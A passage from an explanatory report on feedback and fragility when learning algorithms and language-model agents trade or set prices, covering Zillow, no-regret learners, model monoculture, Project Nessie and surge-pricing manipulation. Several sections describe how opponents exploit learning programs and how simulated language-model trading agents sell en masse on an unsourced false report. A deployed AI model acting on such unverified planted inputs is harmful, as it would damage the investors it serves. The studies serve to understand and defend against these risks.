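| Modulus, investment-grade bonds | 0.847 | 0.139 |
| Modulus, high-yield bonds | 0.592 | 0.091 |

Retraining was further from instability in crises, as measured by the modulus, even though headroom was smaller. Headroom was about 4.4 times smaller for investment-grade bonds, which come from safer companies, and about 4.3 times smaller for high-yield bonds, which come from riskier ones. But dealers widen their spreads in a crisis, which weakens the response of informed customers faster than the headroom shrinks. For investment-grade bonds, the table implies that this response fell roughly 27-fold. The loss of headroom would presumably matter most to a dealer who kept its spread narrow while others widened theirs.

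The data behind these figures are weak. Nagarajan and Ashok had no records of individual dealers' trades. They inferred spreads partly from an index of expected share-price volatility, and used assumed ratios to set the amount of informed trading. Their crisis estimates rest on 74 days, in which they couldn't detect whether volume responded to spreads. They think the data support the ordering from calm to crisis, but not the absolute levels at which retraining would become unstable.

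They also tested the formula in a simulated market by strengthening the response of informed customers until retraining became unstable. The formula predicted a threshold of 4.70, but retraining became unstable at about 3.17, so a dealer relying on the formula could approve a program that was already unstable. The error arose mostly because the formula ignored the liquidity added by the dealer's own trading. With that liquidity included, the formula predicted a threshold of 2.8–3.0.

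The problem gets worse when competitors retrain on data from the same customers. In simulations run once for each number of dealers, the modulus was 0.79 with one dealer, 1.37 with two and 2.48 with three. A dealer could check its own program and still miss the danger, like the two Amazon booksellers.

A larger neural network may not solve the problem. In a market where ordinary retraining was unstable, Nagarajan and Ashok asked a network to estimate how informed trading responds to the spread. At first it got the direction right, but later its estimate changed sign and stayed near zero. They blame the data, which contained too little variation in quotes to reveal the response. A program that was given the general shape of the response, and only had to fit the numbers, settled close to the most profitable spread. (Retraining less thoroughly each time also helped, a remedy that a later section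 takes up.)

### House-price estimates that confirm themselves

The property website Zillow publishes automated estimates of home values, called Zestimates. Buyers and sellers consult them when negotiating, and the sale prices then become training data for later estimates. In *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, Malik and Manzoor (2023) used changes to Zillow's algorithm to measure how strongly people rely on the estimates. They found that raising a home's Zestimate by $10,000 raised its expected sale price by about $1,500, or 15% of the increase.

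A loop gain of 0.15 is far too low to inflate a bubble. If the next estimate depended only on that one sale, an error of $10,000 would shrink to $1,500, then to $225. Malik and Manzoor also assume that errors on different homes are unrelated, so some homes sell for too much and others for too little.

In one model of Zillow's home-value estimates, the harm comes from how the company measures its accuracy. Nobody can observe a home's true value, so Zillow compares its estimate with the sale price. If the estimate has pulled the sale price towards itself, the difference between them understates the error. People then trust the estimate more, which pulls sale prices even closer to it.

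Malik and Manzoor give a hypothetical example of $1 million homes. People who value a home themselves are typically wrong by $10,000. Before anyone can see the algorithm's estimates, the estimates differ from sale prices by $20,000 (the apparent error) and from true values by about $18,700 (the true error). People weigh the two sources by their apparent accuracy, so they first give the algorithm a weight of 20%. This reduces its apparent error to $16,000, so people raise its weight to 28%, which reduces the apparent error to about $14,400. The process ends with a weight of 50% and an apparent error of $10,000, but the true error is still at least $18,700.

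The initial apparent error of $20,000 in this example is exactly on a boundary. If it were any lower, the same formulas would take the weight to 100% and the apparent error to zero. Sale prices would then match the algorithm's estimates, whatever buyers would otherwise have paid. So a fairly accurate algorithm can end up in a worse position than a poor one, because people have more reason to trust it at the start.

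Actual reliance was 15%, well short of either outcome, though it might have been rising. Malik and Manzoor say that their data support the model's assumptions, not the mechanism. But they point out that when Zillow updated its algorithm in June 2021, the range it displays around each estimate grew from 22.7% to 24.7% of the price, even though its average error against sale prices fell from 4.4% to 3.4%. That would make sense if the earlier ranges had been too narrow, but Zillow could have had other reasons to widen them.

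### Why did Zillow stop buying homes?

Zillow also bought homes, made small repairs and resold them. In November 2021 it announced that it would close this business, after reducing the value of the homes on its books by about $304 million in one quarter. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices. It isn't clear that feedback contributed much to the loss, although people sometimes cite the episode as a failure of machine learning.

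The simplest explanation is forecasting error, which doesn't require a feedback loop. Zillow had to predict what a home would sell for months later, and an unexpected turn in the market would make most of its offers wrong in the same direction.

Zillow could also lose money with forecasts that were right on average, because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose every home in a town is worth $300,000, and an algorithm offers $280,000 for half of them and $320,000 for the other half. The average offer is correct, but if owners know roughly what their homes are worth, only those offered $320,000 will sell, and the company overpays by $20,000 on every purchase. Retraining on more data would help only if it made the errors smaller.

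Feedback would require Zillow's own purchases to raise its later estimates. If Zillow made 2% of the purchases in a neighbourhood and overpaid by $20,000 on each, it would raise the average sale price there by $400, which would hardly change estimates based on that average. The loop could be stronger where Zillow bought a much larger share of the homes. The kind of inflated confidence that Malik and Manzoor describe might also have encouraged the company to bid too boldly.

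Data on the offers that owners refused would help to separate these explanations. Forecasting error would affect refused and accepted offers alike, whereas selection by owners would make the accepted offers worse for Zillow than the refused ones. If feedback mattered, Zillow's estimates should have risen more in neighbourhoods where it had recently bought homes. Without evidence of such a rise, forecasting error and selection by owners are enough to explain the loss.

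### Teaching a program to overpay

Nobody in the bond and housing models was trying to mislead the program, but researchers have also studied what a deliberate opponent can do in repeated games, where two players each choose an action in every round and receive payoffs. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

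The calculation treats the opponent's past moves as fixed, even though the opponent might have moved differently against a different learner, so the protection may be weaker than it sounds.

Many standard no-regret algorithms are also mean-based, which means they almost always choose the action with the best average payoff so far. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows how a seller can exploit this. In its example, the buyer is a program that bids for one item per round. The item is worth 0.25 to the buyer in half the rounds, 0.5 in a quarter and 1 in the rest, and the program learns separately for each value. A seller who sets a fixed price can earn at most 0.25 per round on average, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

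Suppose instead that the seller gives the item away for 600 rounds to anyone who bids 1, then charges a price of 1 for the remaining 600. When the item is worth 1, the program keeps buying. When it is worth 0.5, each paid purchase loses what an earlier free one gained, so bidding looks profitable until the last round. When it is worth 0.25, each paid purchase loses three times what a free one gained, so the program stops buying at that value after 200 paid rounds. The seller earns 200 over those rounds, when the program always buys, and another 200 over the last 400, when it buys half the time.

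The seller gets 400 in total instead of 300. With a more elaborate set of options, the seller can get close to 600, the items' full value to the buyer. The program's guarantee still holds. It paid 1 for an item worth 0.5 about 150 times, but it broke even overall, so it did no worse than if it had never bid.

Braverman and colleagues point out that the program has no way to determine whether the high prices are permanent or a brief anomaly, although its behaviour looks foolish to anyone who knows the seller's plan. Never bidding more than the item is worth helps, but in the same example a seller who starts with a high minimum price and lowers it later can still earn 350. The problem may also matter in practice, since research cited by Braverman and colleagues found that most advertisers' bids on the search engine Bing were largely consistent with no-regret learning.

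### One payoff table, round by round

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extends the analysis from sales to other repeated games. A game's Stackelberg value is the most the opponent could earn per round if it announced its strategy in advance and the learner chose its best response. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, a patient opponent can earn at least very close to this value against any no-regret learner. Against a mean-based learner, it can sometimes earn more.

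Their example, with 0.1 in place of a very small number, has these payoffs. The opponent's payoff comes first in each cell, followed by the learner's:

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. If it announced that it would play Bottom more than half the time, the learner would choose Mid and the opponent would lose 2 per round. If it announced that it would play Bottom half the time or less, it would earn at most 0 on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

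Now let the opponent play Top for ten rounds and Bottom for ten, without announcing anything. The learner keeps a running total of what each action would have earned and picks the highest, choosing Left in a tie. (Real mean-based algorithms add some randomness.)

| Round | Opponent plays | Totals before the round: Left, Mid, Right | Learner plays | Opponent earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
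| 1 | Top | 0, 0, 0 | Left | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Top | 0.1, −1, 0 | Left | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3–10 | Top | Left stays highest | Left | 0 each | 0.1 each |
| 11 | Bottom | 1, −10, 0 | Left | 0 | −1 |
| 12 | Bottom | 0, −9, 0 | Left | 0 | −1 |
| 13 | Bottom | −1, −8, 0 | Right | 2 | 0 |
| 14 | Bottom | −2, −7, 0 | Right | 2 | 0 |
| 15–20 | Bottom | Right stays highest | Right | 2 each | 0 each |

From round 11 the learner's best reply is Mid, but Mid did so badly in the first ten rounds that its total doesn't catch up until the game ends. The opponent earns 16 in 20 rounds, or 0.8 per round. It could not have earned anything by announcing its strategy. If each phase lasts 1,000 rounds, the opponent earns about 0.9 per round.

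The learner ends with −1. Always playing Right or always playing Mid would have earned 0, so its regret is only 1. The regret stays at 1 even if each phase lasts 1,000 rounds, so by the usual standard the learner has done almost perfectly.

### A stronger guarantee

Swap regret is a stricter test that groups the rounds by the action the learner chose, then checks whether another action would have done better in each group. In the first 12 rounds the learner played Left, and Right would have earned 1 more. In rounds 13 to 20 it played Right and earned 0, while Mid would have earned 8. Swap regret is therefore 9, and it grows as the phases get longer.

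Deng and colleagues prove that if average swap regret approaches zero, the opponent can't earn more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run. If the learner has almost no swap regret, then in the rounds where it played Right, Right was close to its best reply to the opponent's mixture of moves. The opponent could therefore have announced that mixture and earned about the same, which is at most the Stackelberg value. The same reasoning applies to the learner's other actions. The opponent may still do well, because the Stackelberg value includes any advantage from committing first, but it gains nothing extra by misleading the learner.

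Deng and colleagues show that a learner doesn't always need to minimize swap regret. Ordinary no-regret learning gives the same protection if the learner has only two actions, or if one player's gain is always the other's loss. The first exception doesn't cover a trading program that can buy, hold or sell, because it has three actions. The second doesn't cover all trading, even though one side's profit on a trade is the other's loss, because when other people also trade, an opponent can mislead the program and profit at a third trader's expense. It also doesn't cover the buyer and seller in Braverman's example, who can both gain from a sale.

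Outside these exceptions, weaker learners have no general protection. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any learner without low swap regret, there is some game in which an opponent can earn substantially more than the Stackelberg value. Such a learner may still not be exploitable in the market where it trades.

The stronger guarantee also has limits. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the opponent's advantage may disappear very slowly, and that games with private information or several moves per round require stronger conditions than low swap regret. Real trading usually has both features.

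Exploiting a learner is also harder in a market than in the worked example, where the opponent knew every payoff and lost nothing during the ten rounds of teaching. In a market, it would have to discover what works while paying for its trades. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives an example in which the number of rounds needed to find the Stackelberg strategy against a mean-based learner grows exponentially with the number of actions. The number grows far more slowly against a learner with low swap regret, even though such a learner is harder to exploit.

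The opponent may also no longer be guaranteed at least the Stackelberg value when it faces more than one learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) constructs a game with two no-regret learners in which the opponent earns less.

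## Do many similar models make a market more fragile?

Traders often misjudge prices, but markets still work partly because these mistakes cancel out. If one fund values a share $10 too high and another values it $10 too low, the price ends up roughly right. When many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models, which is called model monoculture, their mistakes tend to be in the same direction and cancel less. This can happen even if every fund chose the best model it could get.

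### Why a million traders can be worth two

Suppose *n* traders each estimate a share's value. Their errors all have variance *σ*², and any two errors have correlation *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. To get the variance of the average error, add up the *n* variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, which are *rσ*² each, and divide by *n*²:

variance of the average error = *rσ*² + (1 − *r*)*σ*²/*n*.

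Extra traders shrink only the second term, so the variance never falls below *rσ*². If a single trader is typically wrong by $10, the average is typically wrong by this much:

| Traders | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 10 | $3.16 | $5.29 | $7.42 | $9.06 |
| 100 | $1.00 | $4.56 | $7.11 | $8.96 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.01 | $4.47 | $7.07 | $8.94 |

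At *r* = 0.5, a million traders do no better than two independent ones. In general, a very large group of traders does as well as 1/*r* independent ones.

A better model can therefore make the market worse. Suppose many traders' estimates are each typically wrong by $10, and their errors have a correlation of 0.1. Their average estimate is then typically wrong by about $3.16. If they all switch to a shared model that is typically wrong by $6, but their errors now have a correlation of 0.8, each trader's error falls by 40%, so none would want to switch back alone. Yet the error in their average estimate rises to about $5.37.

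This formula gives the size of the shared mistake, which is the first push on the price. The effect after that depends on the loop gain, which similarity can raise or lower. The loop gain rises if all the models sell when prices fall, but models can steady the market, however alike they are, if they all buy when the price drops below a sound estimate of value.

### How alike are the models?

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) measured the correlation between language models trading in a simulated market. It first removed the part of each model's behaviour that responded to the gap between price and value, since every trader ought to react to that. The remaining behaviour was still correlated, more strongly among more capable models. The correlation did not differ significantly between models from the same company and models from different companies, so a fund that switches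 to a different supplier may gain less independence than it expects.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites a similar result from a prediction market, where ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The formula above then gives a correlation of nearly 0.7.

There is much less evidence that investors' actual holdings have become more alike because of AI. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) simulates the portfolios of large US investors, with the simulation tuned to resemble the holdings that investors report to the SEC. The similarity of these simulated portfolios rose by 42% between 2013 and 2024, from 0.21 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 means identical proportions of every share. It rose by 58% among institutions that had adopted AI and 19% among the rest. Because the portfolios are synthetic, these increases don't measure real convergence.

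The count of AI-related terms comes from real filings. All of the 50 largest institutions now mention AI, compared with about a quarter in 2016. But a mention in an annual report doesn't show which model a firm uses or whether the firm trades on the model's output.

### One headline, hundreds of sellers

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tested whether similar reactions could crash a market. The researchers prompted each of three language models 324 times: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Every prompt described a holding of 300 shares and the last five minutes of prices. Half of the prompts also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. With that report, Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two models sold in 100%. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding.

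The models differed much more when they saw only prices. Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if its holding had already lost money, and Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired the shares.

The researchers then simulated an hour of trading in a share worth $100, with agents that bought and sold as often as the real models had. When the price falls below $100, ordinary buyers take 80 shares a second for each dollar of discount. The effect of a large sale therefore depends on its speed as well as its size. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, pushes the price down by about $2.50. Selling 220,000 shares over five minutes, or 733 a second, pushes it down by about $9.20.

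Four hundred agents hold 120,000 shares between them, as many as the slower seller sells. But nearly all of them see the false report, and their orders arrive within a single four-minute decision cycle. These are the average deepest falls with and without the agents:

| Shock | No agents | 400 Luna agents | 400 DeepSeek agents | 400 Gemini agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False report | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
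| 120,000 shares sold over ten minutes | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| 220,000 shares sold over five minutes | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% |

The risk of a large price fall rose abruptly with the number of DeepSeek agents. After the false report, the price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300.

Mixing the three models softened a shock only when they responded to it differently. A mixed group of 400 agents deepened the fall caused by the faster seller, but only to 12.8%, compared with 17.3% for DeepSeek alone, because Luna's agents ignored the falling price. Mixing made almost no difference to the effect of the false report, since all three models sold in response to it. With 200 mixed agents, the market still crashed in 92% of runs.

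Varying the timing helped more. When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of runs instead of all of them, but 600 agents still crashed it in 97%. When the DeepSeek agents all decided every minute instead of every four, they deepened the fall caused by the faster seller to 35.9%.

A stop order is a standard precaution for a single investor. When the researchers gave every agent a stop order that sold at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales set off the next. When they instead used a limit that stopped an agent from trading after a 3% loss, without selling anything, the agents did not deepen the fall caused by the faster seller. Combining this limit with an automatic freeze on new orders after a sharp drop held the average fall after the false report to 1.1%. The trading pause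 that US exchanges apply to individual shares never started in 300 runs with the false report, because its price band follows the average price of the last five minutes, which was also falling.

The simulation probably makes crashes too easy. Every agent owns shares in the same company, nobody denies the report, and the only other buyers follow a fixed rule. The market is also thin. In a market five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents to produce a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the more than 150,000 AI trading accounts that Robinhood reported by September 2026, but all 1,500 customers would have to own shares in the same company and rely on the same model's decisions. The experiment is better evidence of how such a crash would happen than of how likely one is.

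### Shared models or shared rules?

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, distinguishes between the opinions that AI investment advisers could share and the automatic safety rules they could share. In Kohli's simulation, the advisers manage between 1% and 15% of a market of 20 large US shares. The advisers are formulas, but Kohli set the correlation of their opinions using studies of real language models.

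The correlation between two clients' opinions depends on how much of each opinion comes from the client's own circumstances (40%), how closely different AI providers agree (0.48), and the chance that both clients use the same provider (0.66, because one company had about 80% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026). This gives

0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49,

so millions of clients are worth about 2.0 independent investors. If every client had a different provider, the 0.66 would drop to zero and the crowd would be worth 3.5. These figures look more precise than they are, because Kohli cites no measurement for the 40%. Over the range of 20–90% that Kohli also simulates, the same formula gives anything from 1.5 to 12 independent investors.

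The safety rules react to the market automatically. Half the clients have a volatility target, which cuts their shareholdings when prices swing more than usual, and 30% have a rule that halves their holdings after a 15% loss. Selling under such rules can set off more selling, and Kohli derives the familiar multiplier 1/(1 − *κ*), where the loop gain *κ* is the amount the advisers sell for each unit the price falls, multiplied by how far each unit of selling lowers the price. If price impact is proportional to order size, *κ* grows in proportion to the advisers' share of the market. If it were 0.2 when they managed 5%, it would reach 1 at 25%, and any shock would then grow without limit.

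Nothing like this happened in the full simulation, where price impact grows with the square root of unabsorbed orders, so each further sale moves the price less. Even when Kohli made impact proportional and gave the rules to every client, the estimated loop gain reached only 0.06, a multiplier of about 1.06. Most of the damage came from many clients selling at once rather than from sales that triggered further sales.

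Kohli measures that damage by the size of the five-day falls that the advisers cause. When they managed 1% of the market, they caused a fall of 0.6% or more 1% of the time. That threshold was 1.4% when they managed 5% of the market and 2.2% when they managed 15%. It didn't rise when more clients used the same provider, because the advisers' opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, while the safety rules made clients sell everything at the same time.

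The remedies that worked therefore changed the rules or the timing of trades, not the models:

| Remedy | Change in the 1-in-100 fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | 0% (±5) |
| Opinions based 80% on the client's circumstances | +6% (±3) |
| Random noise added to each opinion (strongest version) | +12% (±4) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| A cap on the advisers' trading on their busiest days | −35% (±4) |
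| Different safety-rule settings for different clients | −52% (±6) |
| The last three combined | −63% (±4) |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients, and it cut the fall by 59–70% under 14 alternative assumptions. Varied settings worked best against volatility targets. All the advisers react to the same market swings, even if they trade more slowly, but different settings make them react at different points. Slower trading worked better for the rule that sells after a loss, because smaller daily sales add less to the losses that trigger other clients' rules.

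Using several providers did help when one provider's model went wrong. Kohli made the advisers falsely pessimistic for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when the fault affected only a provider with 80% of clients, and by 0.19% when it affected only one of ten equal providers. When every provider received the same false signal, the number of providers hardly mattered.

The conclusion that similar opinions don't cause market-wide selling depends on how the simulation represents opinions. The simulated advisers mostly prefer some shares to others. A real language model might tell clients to sell all their shares, which would be closer to the false-pessimism test than to the main one. Still, in both simulations, mixing models helps little when every model receives the same signal, and spreading out the selling helps more.

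Kohli also replayed past crises with AI advisers added. When the advisers made up 10% of the market, they deepened the 39.7% fall of 2020 by another 8.6 percentage points. They made the final low of 2008 about 1.5 points shallower, because they sold early and the slow decline gave their rules time to switch to buying before prices reached the bottom.

### From calm to crisis

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) argues that better information can make panics more abrupt. In its model, investors choose whether to stay in a market or run. The market's resilience is a number between 0 and 1, and a crisis occurs if the share of investors who run exceeds it. Staying costs *c* and pays *b* if there is no crisis, while running pays nothing. Each investor sees a slightly inaccurate estimate of the market's resilience and runs if the estimate is too low.

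The model has a single threshold, *c*/*b*, below which a crisis occurs. Suppose that staying costs 1 and pays 2, so the threshold is 0.5, and that estimates are spread evenly around the truth. The share of investors who run is then:

| Resilience | Estimates off by up to 0.1 | Estimates off by up to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 40% run, no crisis | 0% run, no crisis |
| 0.48 | 60% run, crisis | 100% run, crisis |

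Better estimates don't move the threshold, so they don't make a crisis more likely, and they keep some investors from running needlessly in the safer market. But they also remove the warning that poor estimates provide, when a growing number of investors leave as conditions worsen. When estimates are good, almost all investors leave at once, and none leave before then.

Speed does change the threshold. Suppose people who try to run succeed only 60% of the time, because they are slow, and AI traders always succeed. The threshold is then 0.3 if all the traders are people, 0.4 if half are AI, and 0.5 if all are AI. A market with a resilience of 0.35 would be safe with people alone but not if half the traders were AI.

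Danielsson and Uthemann also argue that AI systems rely more on common data. If public information is precise enough compared with private information, the same conditions can lead to calm or to a crisis, depending on what investors expect of one another. This partly conflicts with the argument about better estimates, which assumes that AI improves each trader's private information. If private information improves faster than public information, self-fulfilling panics can occur under fewer conditions. We would need data to tell which effect is larger, because the model takes AI's advantages as given.

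### Evidence that points the other way

*Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI investors behave when a run on a fund is possible. Investors can withdraw at today's value or wait for a later return. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave, and those who stay bear that loss. Suppose 100 investors hold one unit each, and the fund must sell 1.25 units of assets to pay out one. If 40 leave, the fund sells 50 units, and the remaining 60 investors share the other 50, about 0.83 each before any return. An investor who expects a run therefore has a reason to withdraw too.

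Thirty Q-learning programs came to act together. They withdrew early far more often when the fund held risky bonds that might pay nothing than when it held shares, although economic conditions were the same. This may be because a program can stop trying to wait after waiting has paid nothing a few times, which may resemble the "artificial stupidity" that Goldstein described.

The type of asset didn't affect language models in the same game. When selling assets was moderately costly, their withdrawals almost always made economic sense. When selling was very costly, they failed to coordinate over a middle range of economic conditions. In the later version, Anand and colleagues attribute the weaker coordination to the models' differing beliefs. Their summary for the European Central Bank, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), describes the language models as less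 prone to runs but less predictable. Disagreement can still be harmful, since the 60 investors who stay in the example lose money even if the 40 who leave had no good reason to.

A 2025 Federal Reserve study by Hansen and Lee also found that language models herd less than people. It counted investors as herding if they set aside their own information to follow other people's trades.

AI traders may also be limited in how far they can replace people. In *The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026), programs learn only from prices, while people have private information about what an asset is worth. The programs start with different settings but end up with the same strategy, and the profit each one earns shrinks towards zero as more of them use it. The most sophisticated people always earn more than the programs, and even people who learn nothing from prices do so when their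 private information is either very good or so poor that prices contain little for the programs to learn.

If the programs depend on informed people, a market with only programs seems unlikely to be profitable for them. But this model fixes the numbers of people and programs, so it doesn't show who would leave. Meng and Chen argue that firms would keep adopting AI after the extra profit had gone, because a manager who fails with the same tools as everyone else is less likely to be blamed. Programs that read news or buy private data would also depend less on prices. Dou and colleagues' proof that the strategies converge assumes that the programs' combined trading has only a weak effect on their own rewards, so it doesn't cover the strong feedback that would matter most in a crash.

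### Why do the findings differ?

Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "herding". In the simulated market in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, each agent reads the false report, judges it without watching the others, and sells. The agents act alike because they received the same input, so none of them is herding by Hansen and Lee's definition. Hansen and Lee's language models could therefore score well on their test and still crash that market. In *The Limits of AI Trading*, "algorithmic herding" means that the programs have learned the same strategy, which also needn't involve copying one another.

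The type of agent also matters. A Q-learning program chooses actions based only on the rewards that earlier actions produced. A language model starts with broad general knowledge, which may help it identify a run as unjustified in a strong economy but can also make it sell on news of an accounting investigation, as many people would.

Small changes to a shared prompt can make language models behave more or less alike. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* added a sentence describing the investor as, say, a retiree, a day trader or a long-term saver, and DeepSeek then sold on the false report in 67% of cases instead of 100%. With 200 agents, this cut the share of runs in which the market crashed from 92% to 4%, although 400 agents still crashed it every time. But Luna, which had never sold merely because the price fell, did so when the prompt described the investor as a momentum trader. Tests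 that give every agent the same prompt may therefore overstate how similarly real customers' agents would behave, while tests with varied prompts may understate it if most customers keep a broker's default.

The experiments also differ in whether selling lowers the price. In the fund game, everyone who withdraws gets the same amount, however many others withdraw, and those who stay bear the cost. In the simulated share market, each sale lowers the price that the next agent sees. A model that rarely withdraws in the fund game might still sell after prices fall in the share market, which can deepen a crash it didn't start.

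None of these studies observed the trades of real AI accounts. Brokers could add up those accounts' net buying and selling each day without revealing any customer's orders. In 240 simulated markets, Kohli found that an index combining this total with recent price swings and price impact explained 56% of the variation in later severe falls (measured on a logarithmic scale), while the concentration of AI providers explained none.

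## Where outside finance does the same weakness appear?

Retailers, ride-hailing companies, carmakers and electricity suppliers also use programs whose reactions change the signals they react to. Most of these programs either follow fixed rules or have workings that their owners keep secret, so they are better evidence about feedback than about machine learning. They can also be easier to provoke profitably than traders, because someone who has pushed up a share price has to sell before it falls back, while a shop that has pushed up the price of toasters can keep selling them.

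### Project Nessie

Many online shops automatically adjust their prices in response to one another's, as the two sellers of the fly book did. Those sellers presumably started their spiral by accident, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon deliberately used an algorithm, code-named Project Nessie, to get rivals' programs to raise their prices. According to the FTC's complaint, quoted by GeekWire, the algorithm picked products on which it predicted other online stores would follow a price rise, raised those prices, and kept them up when the others followed. The FTC puts the excess profit at more than $1 billion (Fortune, 2023).

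According to the complaint described in Insurance Journal's *New FTC Court Filing* (2023), Amazon began testing in 2010 whether other retailers tracked its prices. TechSpot, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the algorithm restored the earlier price if a competitor such as Target didn't follow an increase.

A failed price rise costs a seller little if it quickly puts the price back. Suppose a shop buys toasters for $16 and sells 1,000 a day at $20, for a daily profit of $4,000. It then tries $21. If its rivals also raise their prices, it sells 980 a day and earns $4,900. If they don't, it sells 700 and earns $3,500. A failure that lasts one day costs $500, while a success that lasts 100 days earns an extra $90,000, so the shop makes more money overall even if its rivals follow only once in 180 attempts. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a seller can profit without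 predicting its rivals' responses very well.

Rival shops have little reason to fix this weakness in their pricing programs. A trading firm loses money when someone provokes its program, but a shop whose program follows a rival's price rise may well earn more too. Shoppers pay the higher prices and can't change either shop's program.

Amazon says the FTC has misunderstood the tool. Its spokesman Tim Doyle said Nessie was meant to stop Amazon's price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low. Search Engine Land's *Amazon’s ‘secret ad pricing scheme’ revealed in previously redacted documents* also quotes him saying that it ran on a subset of products for a few years, "didn't work as intended", and was scrapped several years ago. But in its complaint, the FTC says Amazon considered Nessie "an incredible success".

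The price matching Doyle describes is also a feedback loop, but it pushes prices down. If two shops each undercut the other by 1%, every full round lowers the price by about 2%, and the price halves in about 35 rounds. A program that raises a price and waits for rivals to follow could end such a spiral, but it could also raise a price that was already profitable. Finding out which Nessie did would require comparing its prices with what the same products cost before price matching drove them down.

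The court has yet to decide the FTC's case against Amazon. A federal judge in Seattle let the FTC's core claims go ahead in 2024 (IBTimes UK, *Shopping Elsewhere Will Not Save You*). In October 2026 he refused to delay the trial (Koenig, 2026, *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*), and a week later Amazon asked him to drop the claims about Nessie (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*). At a hearing in December 2026, economists for the two sides disagreed about the effects of Amazon's pricing policies (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Hearing Spotlights Economics Of FTC's Antitrust Suit*). The non-jury trial is due to start in late March 2027.

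The FTC's word "predicts" could refer to a trained model or just to a list of rivals that had followed before. The rivals' programs need not have used machine learning, since a one-line rule is enough to match a competitor's price.

### Drivers who log off together

Uber and Lyft raise fares when there are too few drivers to meet demand. This surge pricing is designed as negative feedback, because higher fares attract drivers and put off some riders, which ends the shortage. But one of its main inputs is the number of drivers with the app switched on, which drivers control.

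In May 2019 the local television station WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, were creating shortages on purpose. According to its story, *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, 120 to 150 drivers would gather in a parking lot and, several times a night, all turn off their apps for a minute or two. When the fare was high enough, they turned the apps back on and took it. One driver told ABC7 News that they did this five minutes before a plane landed, and that fares rose by $10, $12 or sometimes $19. Gizmodo's *Are Uber and Lyft Drivers Gaming Surge Pricing* notes that company policies already prohibited such manipulation.

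This is close to spoofing, except that the drivers hid rides they wanted to sell instead of displaying orders they didn't want to trade. Two minutes offline cost a driver who normally makes $25 an hour only about 83 cents, and less if they would have spent that time waiting in the parking lot anyway.

It is less clear how much the drivers gained. They reported the amounts themselves, and fares might have risen somewhat without the trick because a landing plane brings real customers.

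The trick also needs nearly everyone to take part. If 20 of 130 drivers stay logged on and 20 people ask for a ride, there is a car for every rider and no reason for a surge. Each driver would also gain by logging on just before the others, while the fare is high and there is no competition. Drivers in a parking lot can see one another and agree on a signal, which would be much harder across a whole city. A single owner of a large fleet of self-driving cars wouldn't have this problem, since it could withdraw as many cars as it liked.

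The drivers knew which way the fare would move, and the app showed them when it had moved far enough. They didn't need to know how the companies calculate fares or whether a learned model was involved, so keeping the formula secret gave little protection. Lyft responded by threatening to remove drivers who tampered with surge pricing (Youn and Theodorou, 2019, *Lyft says drivers tampering with surge pricing could be booted*).

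### Cars that amplify one another's braking

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed but slows it down when it gets too close to the car in front. Each car reacts to the gap and to the speed of the car ahead, and the car behind then reacts to it in the same way. A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance in the first car's speed shrinks on its way to the last. If the disturbance grows, light braking at the front can become a traffic jam with no visible cause.

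The gain between cars, *g*, is the size of the speed swing in one car divided by the size of the swing in the car ahead. String stability requires that the gain not exceed 1 for swings of any duration. On an open road the last car has no effect on the first, so the swing passes down the line once and is multiplied by *g* at each car. After *n* cars it is *g*ⁿ times its original size, whereas in a loop the echoes add up to 1/(1 − *g*).

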